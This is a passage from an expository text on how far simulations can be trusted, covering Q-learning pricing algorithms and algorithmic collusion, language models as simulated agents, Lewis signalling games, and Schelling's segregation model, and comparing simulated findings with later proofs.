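In their critique of the study, den Boer and colleagues constructed a pair of rules for the two-price market that passes the punishment test even though the firms are not in equilibrium. If firm 1 undercuts, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one, so firm 1 loses by undercutting as long as $\delta$ is above 0.27. But if firm 2 undercuts, both firms go straight back to the high price, so firm 2 could gain by undercutting, and a test that forces only firm 1 to cut its price would not detect this.

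Such lopsided pairs cannot have been common in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment. The firms started out identical, so in a lopsided pair the firm forced to cut its price would have been the unpunished one about half the time, and its cut would have been profitable. Since fewer than 5% of cuts were profitable, at most about a tenth of runs could have ended this way. The test covers only one-period cuts, though, and den Boer and colleagues would also like to see permanent price changes tested.

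They also simulated the two-price market 1,000 times. In 41% of runs, both firms learned win-stay, lose-shift, the rule that the two-option learner uses. A firm following it here charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last time, and the low price otherwise. Another 2.4% of runs ended with both firms using GRIM, and 3.6% with both always charging the low price. These are the only three equilibria in this market when each firm remembers one period. The remaining 53% of runs ended with rules that were not in equilibrium. Overall, both firms still charged the high price about 75% of the time, so many of the high prices did not come from collusive equilibria.

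With 15 prices, the evidence for equilibrium is better. In half the runs of the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, both firms were responding optimally to each other at the prices they actually charged. The profit gain in those runs was also 85%. Across all the runs, firms lost only 0.2% on average by not responding optimally.

### High prices through ignorance

Firms can also keep prices high because they have not discovered that undercutting pays. Suppose the two firms in the small market have no memory and care only about the current period. Both charge the high price and earn 0.3375 each. Their entries for the low price are still 0.2229, from a time when they both charged it. Either firm could earn 0.3679 by undercutting, but it can learn this only by trying. With a learning rate of 0.15, a firm has to charge the low price ten times while its rival charges the high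 one before the low price has the higher entry.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, showed how much prices depend on this part of the learning rule. Their "asynchronous" algorithms learn only from the price they charged, as Q-learning does. Their "synchronous" algorithms also calculate what they would have earned at other prices, so they would take the 0.3679 into account immediately. Asynchronous learning can lead to prices close to the monopoly level, while synchronous learning can lead to competitive prices. The longer version, *The impact of artificial intelligence design on pricing* (2024), finds this contrast even when the algorithms give no weight to future profits. The threat of punishment cannot explain high prices in that case, because punishment would reduce only future profits.

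Too little exploration can have a similar effect. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated algorithms that operate batteries and quickly reach decisions that look collusive, and showed that imperfect exploration, rather than great sophistication, could be the cause. In *Collusion by mistake* (2024), they and Nikolay Tchakarov argued that more sophisticated algorithms might compete harder. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Explore-then-Exploit Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, studied a different learning procedure that can also raise prices, in which firms set random prices for a while and then exploit what they have estimated from the results.

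Insufficient exploration does not fully explain the 2020 results, because the profit gain tended to be largest when the firms explored extensively and fell again only at extreme levels of exploration. But in *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that learning algorithms sometimes arrive at high prices even where collusion is impossible by design. They distinguish this "spurious" collusion from the genuine kind and examine how the rate and type of exploration affect which one occurs. A claim about algorithmic collusion therefore needs to specify the market, the learning rule and how the algorithm explores.

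### Time scale and parameters

Den Boer and colleagues calculated that, at a discount factor of 0.95, everything a firm earns after period 165 adds less than 0.1% to its total discounted profit. In the first 165 periods, the algorithms choose almost every price at random. They still earn more than the competitive profit, but only because most of the available prices are above the competitive one. Random pricing produces a profit gain of about 50%. If the available prices were spread evenly around the competitive level, random pricing would earn the firms over a fifth less than the competitive profit.

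More patient firms would care about later periods. If firms change their prices daily and the annual interest rate is 3.7%, the discount factor is about 0.9999, and the first 84,516 periods matter. But the runs in the middle of Calvano and colleagues' grid took an average of 850,000 periods to converge. That is more than 2,300 years of daily price changes, or about 19 months at one change a minute. And in the two-price market, the share of runs that ended in a collusive equilibrium fell towards zero as the discount factor approached 1.

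Calvano and colleagues had described the time scale as an open issue. They pointed out that profits start to rise long before convergence, and that firms could train their algorithms before using them. When they paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then regained most of that loss in less than a tenth of the original time.

Simply exploring for a shorter time does not solve the problem. Den Boer and colleagues varied $\beta$ in the two-price market:

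| $\beta$ | Periods before win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium | Runs ending in a collusive equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 123 | 1% |
| $10^{-3}$ | 1,231 | 16% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 12,309 | 46% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 123,086 | 54% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1,230,860 | 55% |

Win-stay, lose-shift is not a best reply to itself while a rival still sets more than 29% of its prices at random. Once it becomes a best reply, both firms have to discover the benefit of high prices at about the same time, because a firm that discovers it first loses profit to its rival and may switch back. If exploration fades too quickly, the firms run out of chances to discover it together.

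A firm may not want to use Q-learning in the first place. Den Boer and colleagues matched it against Exp3, a standard algorithm that favours prices with good past results and ignores what the rival charged. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the firm's discounted profit gain was:

| | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses Q-learning | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Firm uses Exp3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

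The choice of algorithm is thus another prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better with Exp3 whatever the other uses. In the version of their paper published in 2026, den Boer and colleagues argue that competitors that must commit to the same algorithm, settings and starting time may need an explicit cartel agreement.

Evidence from real markets is inconclusive. Assad and colleagues found that after pricing software spread among German petrol stations, profit margins rose only where several competitors used it. This is consistent with collusion, but firms rarely disclose how their software works, so the finding does not show that the stations' programs learn as Calvano and colleagues' programs do.

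### A proof for identical learners

Emilio Calvano is also an author of a proof that Q-learners can collude in a simpler setting. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, published in its final form in 2025, studied two players who remember one round and share a single Q-table. They start by always defecting and end up with win-stay, lose-shift. Without exploration, this happens in three phases:

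1. Both players defect in every round, and the entry for defecting after mutual defection falls towards the value of defecting forever. The entry for cooperating there starts above that value, so it eventually becomes the higher of the two. Both players then begin to cooperate after mutual defection.
2. The players now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The entry for defecting after mutual cooperation moves towards the value of alternating. If the entry for cooperating there started above that value, the players eventually begin to cooperate after mutual cooperation as well.
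3. The players cooperate in every round. The entry for doing so rises towards the value of permanent cooperation, so they never switch back.

For the two-price market with a discount factor of 0.95, the starting entry for the high price must be between 4.46 and 5.57 after mutual defection, and between 5.57 and 6.75 after mutual cooperation. Den Boer and colleagues set the starting entries by Calvano and colleagues' method, which makes both 4.56. That is too low after mutual cooperation, so without exploration, two players sharing this table would alternate between high and low prices forever.

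The payoffs matter too. Defecting for one round must gain a player less than it later loses, which requires

$$\delta > \frac{\text{payoff for defecting alone} - \text{payoff for mutual cooperation}}{\text{payoff for mutual cooperation} - \text{payoff for mutual defection}}.$$

The two-price market meets this condition when $\delta$ is above 0.27. With the payoffs in Axelrod's tournaments, the right-hand side is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough and the theorem does not apply.

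A second theorem allows for exploration. If the exploration and learning rates are small enough, then with high probability the players reach either win-stay, lose-shift or the alternating rule of the second phase. Bertrand and colleagues count both as cooperative, but the alternating rule is not an equilibrium and produces only half the possible profit gain. They ran 100 simulations for each combination of the two rates. Cooperation was likely when both rates were small and disappeared at an exploration rate of 0.2.

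The theorems prove part of the claim from the pricing simulations, that Q-learners with a memory can move from competition to a collusive equilibrium without being told to collude. They do not show how often independent firms with 15 prices will do so, or how soon. The theorems also assume that both players share a table and so change their rule at the same moment, which removes the main obstacle that den Boer and colleagues identified. Bertrand and colleagues regard this assumption as their main limitation, but they cite simulations by Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn in which learners with separate tables still cooperated most of the time.

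### Language models as simulated agents

Once a Q-learner has stopped learning, its table lists what it will do in every state. Some researchers now use language models as agents instead. They describe a situation in words and treat the model's reply as the agent's decision, but nobody has written down the rule that connects the situation to the decision.

The wording of the instructions, the model version and the sampling settings, which control how random the replies are, therefore act as parameters. They are harder to explore than a success probability between 0 and 1. There is no obvious way to draw a random sample from all possible wordings, so even if a result holds for twenty paraphrases, we can't tell how many others it would fail for. A company may also withdraw a model, after which nobody can repeat the runs.

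*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites Larooij and Törnberg's argument that language models make simulations harder to validate because the models are black boxes with cultural biases and random outputs. The paper simulates how companies, regulators, investors and customers respond to AI benchmarks, the tests used to compare AI systems. To limit the validation problem, it gives language models only some of the decisions. They decide how the institutions spend their money or whether to regulate, while fixed rules determine test scores and the behavior of 51 customer groups.

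The simulation can also run with simple rules in place of the language models. Dave and colleagues base claims about frequency and direction on many runs of this rule-based version. They run the language-model version fewer times, mainly to examine the reasons the models give and to check that the results have the same direction. Keeping some test questions and scoring weights private brought scores closer to customer satisfaction on most benchmarks, but further from it on a few. Dave and colleagues treat this result as a hypothesis for others to test, not a prediction.

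A researcher can also run the simulation with several language models, using the same random seeds for each. If the program keeps the random events in the rule-based part the same across runs, differences between the runs come from the models' replies. The researcher still has to run each model several times, because its replies may vary even when those events are the same.

### Claims about models and claims about people

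In the pricing studies, a firm could install the very program that the researchers simulated, so only the market is a model. A language model playing a voter or a shopper is standing in for somebody else. The evidence required depends on which of them the claim is about:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This language model usually cooperates when given these instructions | Many runs with that model and wording |
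| Language models usually cooperate | Runs with several models, versions and wordings |
| People usually cooperate | A comparison with people in the same game |
| A group of people will keep cooperating | A comparison that also covers how much people differ |

A simple algorithm and a person can behave very differently in the same market. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful Q-learners adopted win-stay, lose-shift. People playing against the algorithms used a range of strategies, and the results varied greatly.

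Language models tend to lack this variety. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes them as acting like an "average persona". In a number-guessing game, for example, GPT-4 often chose 33, 50 and 66, as people do, but it chose less popular numbers much more rarely than people did. Of the 21 simulation studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed, most compared their results with real data, but fewer than half checked how much the agents' behaviour varied. Most of those that did reported less variation than among people.

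A model of crowds by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows why this can matter. Suppose each of 100 people joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first person starts alone, the second follows, and eventually everyone joins. If everybody has the average threshold of 49.5, nobody joins. Even halving the spread of thresholds around that average prevents the riot, because nobody is then willing to start. A simulation could therefore reproduce people's average behaviour perfectly and still get the group's outcome wrong.

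Other results need less variety among agents. Wu and colleagues mention a simulation in which language models reproduced Schelling's segregated neighbourhoods even though the agents were fairly similar. They recommend deciding how much variety a research question requires, then reporting the variation in behaviour as well as the average. If the agents vary too little, researchers should claim only broad group-level patterns.

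Wu and colleagues also warn against treating a match with past events as evidence that a simulation can predict new ones, since the model's training data may have included accounts of those events. Similarly, a language model may play tit-for-tat in a repeated game because it was trained on some of the many published accounts of Axelrod's tournaments. Renaming the moves and changing the story is a useful check, but models can sometimes recognise a situation even after researchers have removed the identifying details.

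## What happened when proofs followed simulations

The theorem about identical Q-learners confirmed only part of what the pricing simulations had suggested. Two older models allow a fuller comparison of simulation with proof, because mathematicians proved several theorems about them years after the first simulations. One is a game in which two players develop a code, and the other is Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods.

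### Signalling games

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games in 1969 to explain how words could get their meaning by convention. Sceptics had objected that people make conventions by agreement and need a language to agree on anything. In Lewis's game, a sender sees which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one right act, and both players earn 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise.

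With two states and two signals, there are two perfect codes: signal A for state 1 and signal B for state 2, or the reverse. The players can also settle into pooling, a Nash equilibrium in which the sender ignores the state and the receiver ignores the signal.

In *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2008) describes a simple way to learn the game, in which players choose each action with a probability proportional to the rewards it has earned so far. The sender has an urn for each state, which starts with one ball for each signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, which starts with one ball for each act. Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn and puts it back. They each add another ball of the kind they drew after a success, and leave the urns unchanged after a failure.

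Suppose the first state is 1, the sender draws A, and the receiver draws act 1. The sender's urn for state 1 now holds two balls for A and one for B, and the receiver's urn for A holds two balls for act 1 and one for act 2. The chance of success on the next play rises from 50% to 51.4%. The players don't need to know that they are playing a game, or that there is another player.

Skyrms simulated the two-state game with an evolving population in 1996 and with these learners in 2006. Every run ended in a perfect code when the states were equally likely, according to *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* (Barrett and Zollman, 2008). In 1996 Skyrms had called the emergence of meaning "a moral certainty". The results led to a conjecture that perfect codes would also emerge with more states, or with states that were not equally likely.

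### The proof for two states

*Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) proved that the simulations were right about the simplest game. The learners' success rate approaches 100% with probability 1, and they are equally likely to settle on either of the two codes.

The sender and receiver always add balls together, so the sender's urns are enough to describe the whole system. Let $x_{1A}$ be the share of the sender's balls that are in the urn for state 1 and stand for signal A, and so on. The chance of success on the next play is

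$$\frac12+\frac{Q^2}{2D},\qquad Q=x_{1A}x_{2B}-x_{1B}x_{2A},$$

where $D$ is a positive number that also depends on the four shares. $Q$ is zero when the sender's two urns contain the same mix of signals, so that the signals carry no information. At every such point the chance of success is one half, and the expected change in the shares is zero. These points form a whole surface, and the learners start on it.

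Each new ball changes the shares less than the one before, so a run might slow down and never get away from the surface. Argiento and colleagues first showed that $Q^2$ tends to grow, so every run must approach either a perfect code or the surface. They then had to rule out the surface. Over most of it, random variation after $n$ plays can push $Q$ about $1/\sqrt n$ away from zero, and from there $Q$ has a fair chance of never returning. A run gets this chance repeatedly, so the probability that it approaches the surface forever is zero.

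This argument fails at the edges of the surface, where a state or a signal has almost none of the balls and random variation is much smaller. Argiento and colleagues dealt with the edges by comparing the process with a simpler urn whose behaviour mathematicians already understood.

### Larger games and unequal states

The wider conjecture was false. Skyrms, in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, explains why signaling can fail to evolve when the states are not equally likely. Suppose state 1 occurs 90% of the time and every receiver always chooses act 1, which succeeds 90% of the time. Half the senders always send A and the other half always send B. A receiver that starts paying attention to the signals will succeed only half the time, so selection removes it. If the states are equally likely, receivers that ignore the signals also succeed only half the time, so the newcomer is at no disadvantage.

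Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, proved that almost every starting population that follows the replicator dynamic reaches a perfect code when there are two equally likely states. A substantial set of starting populations does not reach one when one of the two states is more likely than the other, or when there are three or more states, whatever their probabilities. Pawlowitsch (2008), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system*, also showed that a population can get trapped using two signals for one state, or one signal for two states.

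With three equally likely states, for example, the sender may use A for states 1 and 2, and either B or C for state 3. When the receiver hears A, it guesses between acts 1 and 2, so the players succeed two thirds of the time. If the sender alone starts using B for state 2 and keeps C for state 3, the receiver always chooses the wrong act in state 2, and the success rate drops to one half.

Simulations had found such codes too. When Zollman simulated evolving populations with three states, 4.7% of the runs ended in one. Jeffrey Barrett's *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* (2006) found them among reinforcement learners. Barrett and Zollman give failure rates for 1,000 runs of a million plays each:

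| States and signals | Runs with a success rate below 80% |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 21.9% |
| 8 | 59.4% |

(With eight states, a code can be imperfect and still succeed 87.5% of the time, so the last figure may leave some out.)

Argiento and colleagues were not sure that learners could end up in these codes, because learning is so slow that longer runs might have escaped them. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that they can. A code can be drawn as a pattern of lines, with a line between each state and every signal that the sender keeps using for it. If the states are equally likely, learning has a positive probability of ending in any pattern where every state and every signal has a line, and no line joins a state that has several signals to a signal that has several states. The imperfect three-state code meets both conditions.

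The theorem also shows that the success rate need not end above one half, as it always did in Barrett and Zollman's runs for reasons they could not explain. With four states, the sender could use A for the first three and B, C and D for the fourth, which gives a success rate of exactly one half. The corresponding code for eight states succeeds only a quarter of the time. Both patterns meet Hu and colleagues' conditions, so both have a positive probability. They must be rare, however, because none of the 1,000 eight-state runs had a success rate below one half, which puts the probability of such a low rate after a million plays below about 0.3%. The theorem shows that these codes are possible, which the runs could not do, but it does not show how often they occur.

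Hu and colleagues' theorem does not cover unequal states. The evidence that unequal states can lead reinforcement learners to pooling comes from simulations that Argiento and colleagues mention.

Small changes to the model, such as adding mutation, can restore perfect codes. Skyrms reports a result by Josef Hofbauer and Huttegger that, with two states and small, equal mutation rates, almost all populations reach a perfect code unless the more likely state has a probability above about 0.78. For three states, simulations with mutation always ended close to a perfect code, but a full proof is difficult. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues point out in *Some dynamics of signaling games* (2014) that a model with separate populations of senders and receivers has 52 dimensions.

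The results also depend on the learning rule. When Barrett and Zollman added two balls after a success and removed one after a failure, the share of runs in the highest band of success rates in the eight-state game rose from 41% to 89%. Skyrms withdrew his claim of moral certainty, writing "I was wrong", but still holds that signalling can often emerge spontaneously.

### Schelling's model of segregation

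In Schelling's case, the first theorems were about a different model from the one he had simulated. *An Analysis of One-Dimensional Schelling Segregation* (Brandt, Immorlica and colleagues, 2012) uses a version close to his. People of two types sit in a ring in random order. Each person is content if at least half of their $2w$ nearest neighbours, $w$ on either side, share their type. At each step, the program picks two people at random and swaps them if they are of opposite types and both discontented. The process stops when no more swaps are possible.

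Schelling's own simulations were small. On a line of 60 people with $w=4$, discontented people moved to the nearest acceptable place, and most ended up in segregated neighbourhoods. He also simulated a partly empty grid and concluded that segregation was practically inevitable. In his experiments, people who wanted at least half their neighbours to be of their own type ended up with about 80% on average. For comparison, if 60 people in a ring with $w=4$ split into two solid blocks, the average would be about 92%.

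The rule is awkward to analyse because it can stop in many different arrangements, so there is no single long-run distribution to calculate. H. Peyton Young got around this with a model in which people in a ring with $w=1$ occasionally make the mistake of accepting a swap that leaves them worse off. He proved that as mistakes become rarer, in the infinitely long run the population spends nearly all its time divided into one block of each type. Junfu Zhang later proved similar results in two dimensions, according to *Schelling Segregation with Strategic Agents* (2018). Like other long-run theorems, these do not establish how long the population takes to get there.

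Without mistakes, a run of five people of the same type can never break up when $w=4$, because each has the other four among their eight neighbours and so is always content. Brandt and colleagues call a same-type run of $w+1$ or more people a firewall.

Counting the firewalls present at the start is enough to rule out complete segregation in a long ring. In a random ring of $n$ people, runs have an average length of two, so there are about $n/2$ of them. One run in 16 has at least five people, which makes about $n/32$ firewalls. The next firewall is of the opposite type with probability 16/31, and a border always remains between two firewalls of opposite types. The final arrangement therefore has at least about $n/62$ borders, and its clusters average at most about 62 people, however long the ring is.

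For Young's $w=1$, the same count gives an average cluster size of at most six. In a ring of 1,000 people, half of each type, his theorem gives two blocks of 500, while the rule without mistakes leaves well over a hundred clusters.

The upper bound from this count roughly doubles whenever $w$ increases by one. Brandt and colleagues proved a much stronger result, that the average cluster length grows no faster than $w^2$. Their proof uses stretches where one type starts with a clear majority. Members of the minority there are discontented and tend to leave. If they do so before too many agents of the majority type leave the area just outside, the stretch becomes a firewall.

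This race resembles counting votes in an election. If one candidate receives $a$ votes and another receives $b$, with $a>b$, the first candidate leads throughout the count with probability

$$\frac{a-b}{a+b}.$$

Here the majority's advantage is about $\sqrt w$ out of roughly $w$ people, so the probability is about $1/\sqrt w$ at each end of the stretch and $1/w$ for both ends together. A section of $6w$ people therefore produces a firewall with probability at least about $1/w$. About $w$ such sections, which cover a distance proportional to $w^2$, will usually contain firewalls of both types, and no cluster can extend past a firewall of the other type.

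Schelling's runs were a better guide than Young's theorem to what the rule does without mistakes, because they showed clusters forming and then persisting. But his line of 60 people was too short to show how large clusters get in a big population. It was shorter even than the limit of 62 from the simple count. Brandt and colleagues conclude that results from small communities need not carry over to large ones. They add that studies of real cities consistently find more clustering than chance would produce, but less than complete segregation.

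Other versions of the model behave differently again. *Exponential Segregation in a Two-Dimensional Schelling Model with Tolerant Individuals* (Immorlica, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2015) studies a grid where people are content with slightly less than half their neighbours being of their own type. It proves that single-type regions grow exponentially with the area of a neighbourhood. With $w=4$, a square neighbourhood covers 81 places, so one region could easily be larger than a simulated city. *Minority population in the one-dimensional Schelling model of segregation* (2015) returns to the ring where people make no mistakes, but makes one type a minority. Segregation then ranges from negligible to complete.

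### Which conclusions held

Here are the main simulated conclusions next to the later theorems:

| Conclusion | What the runs covered | Later theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely states lead to a perfect code | The same game | True, with probability 1 for learners and from almost every start for populations |
| So do larger games and unequal states | Only the two-state game with equal states | False |
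| Three states sometimes lead to an imperfect code | The same game | True |
| Success rates always end above one half | Games with three, four and eight states | False, but exceptions are rare |
| Schelling's rule segregates whole populations | Small populations | False for a long ring with equal numbers of each type |

The first and third conclusions are about games that researchers had simulated. The second and fifth extend a result to larger games or populations that nobody had simulated. The fourth is about simulated games, but it includes the word "always", and a thousand runs are too few to reveal every rare outcome.

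More simulation would have exposed some of these mistakes without any theorem. Barrett found imperfect codes by adding a third state, and simulating longer rings would have shown that clusters in Schelling's model stop growing with the population. Proofs were needed to show that two-state learners never fail in the long run and that imperfect codes can last forever.

Researchers can also apply a theorem too broadly. Young's theorem is correct, but anyone who used it to predict the outcome of Schelling's original rule would expect two large blocks, when that rule produces many small clusters. The outcomes differ because Young added mistakes by the agents to make the model tractable.

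Theorems exist for both of these models, so they are not a random sample of simulations. Mathematicians are most likely to succeed in proving results about models with short rules and symmetrical assumptions, which are also easier to program correctly. Simulations of more complicated agents may therefore be wrong more often. But a proof that overturns a well-known result attracts attention, so failures may be easier to find than confirmations. To estimate how often simulated conclusions hold, someone would have to choose a set of them before knowing which ones mathematicians would prove or refute.
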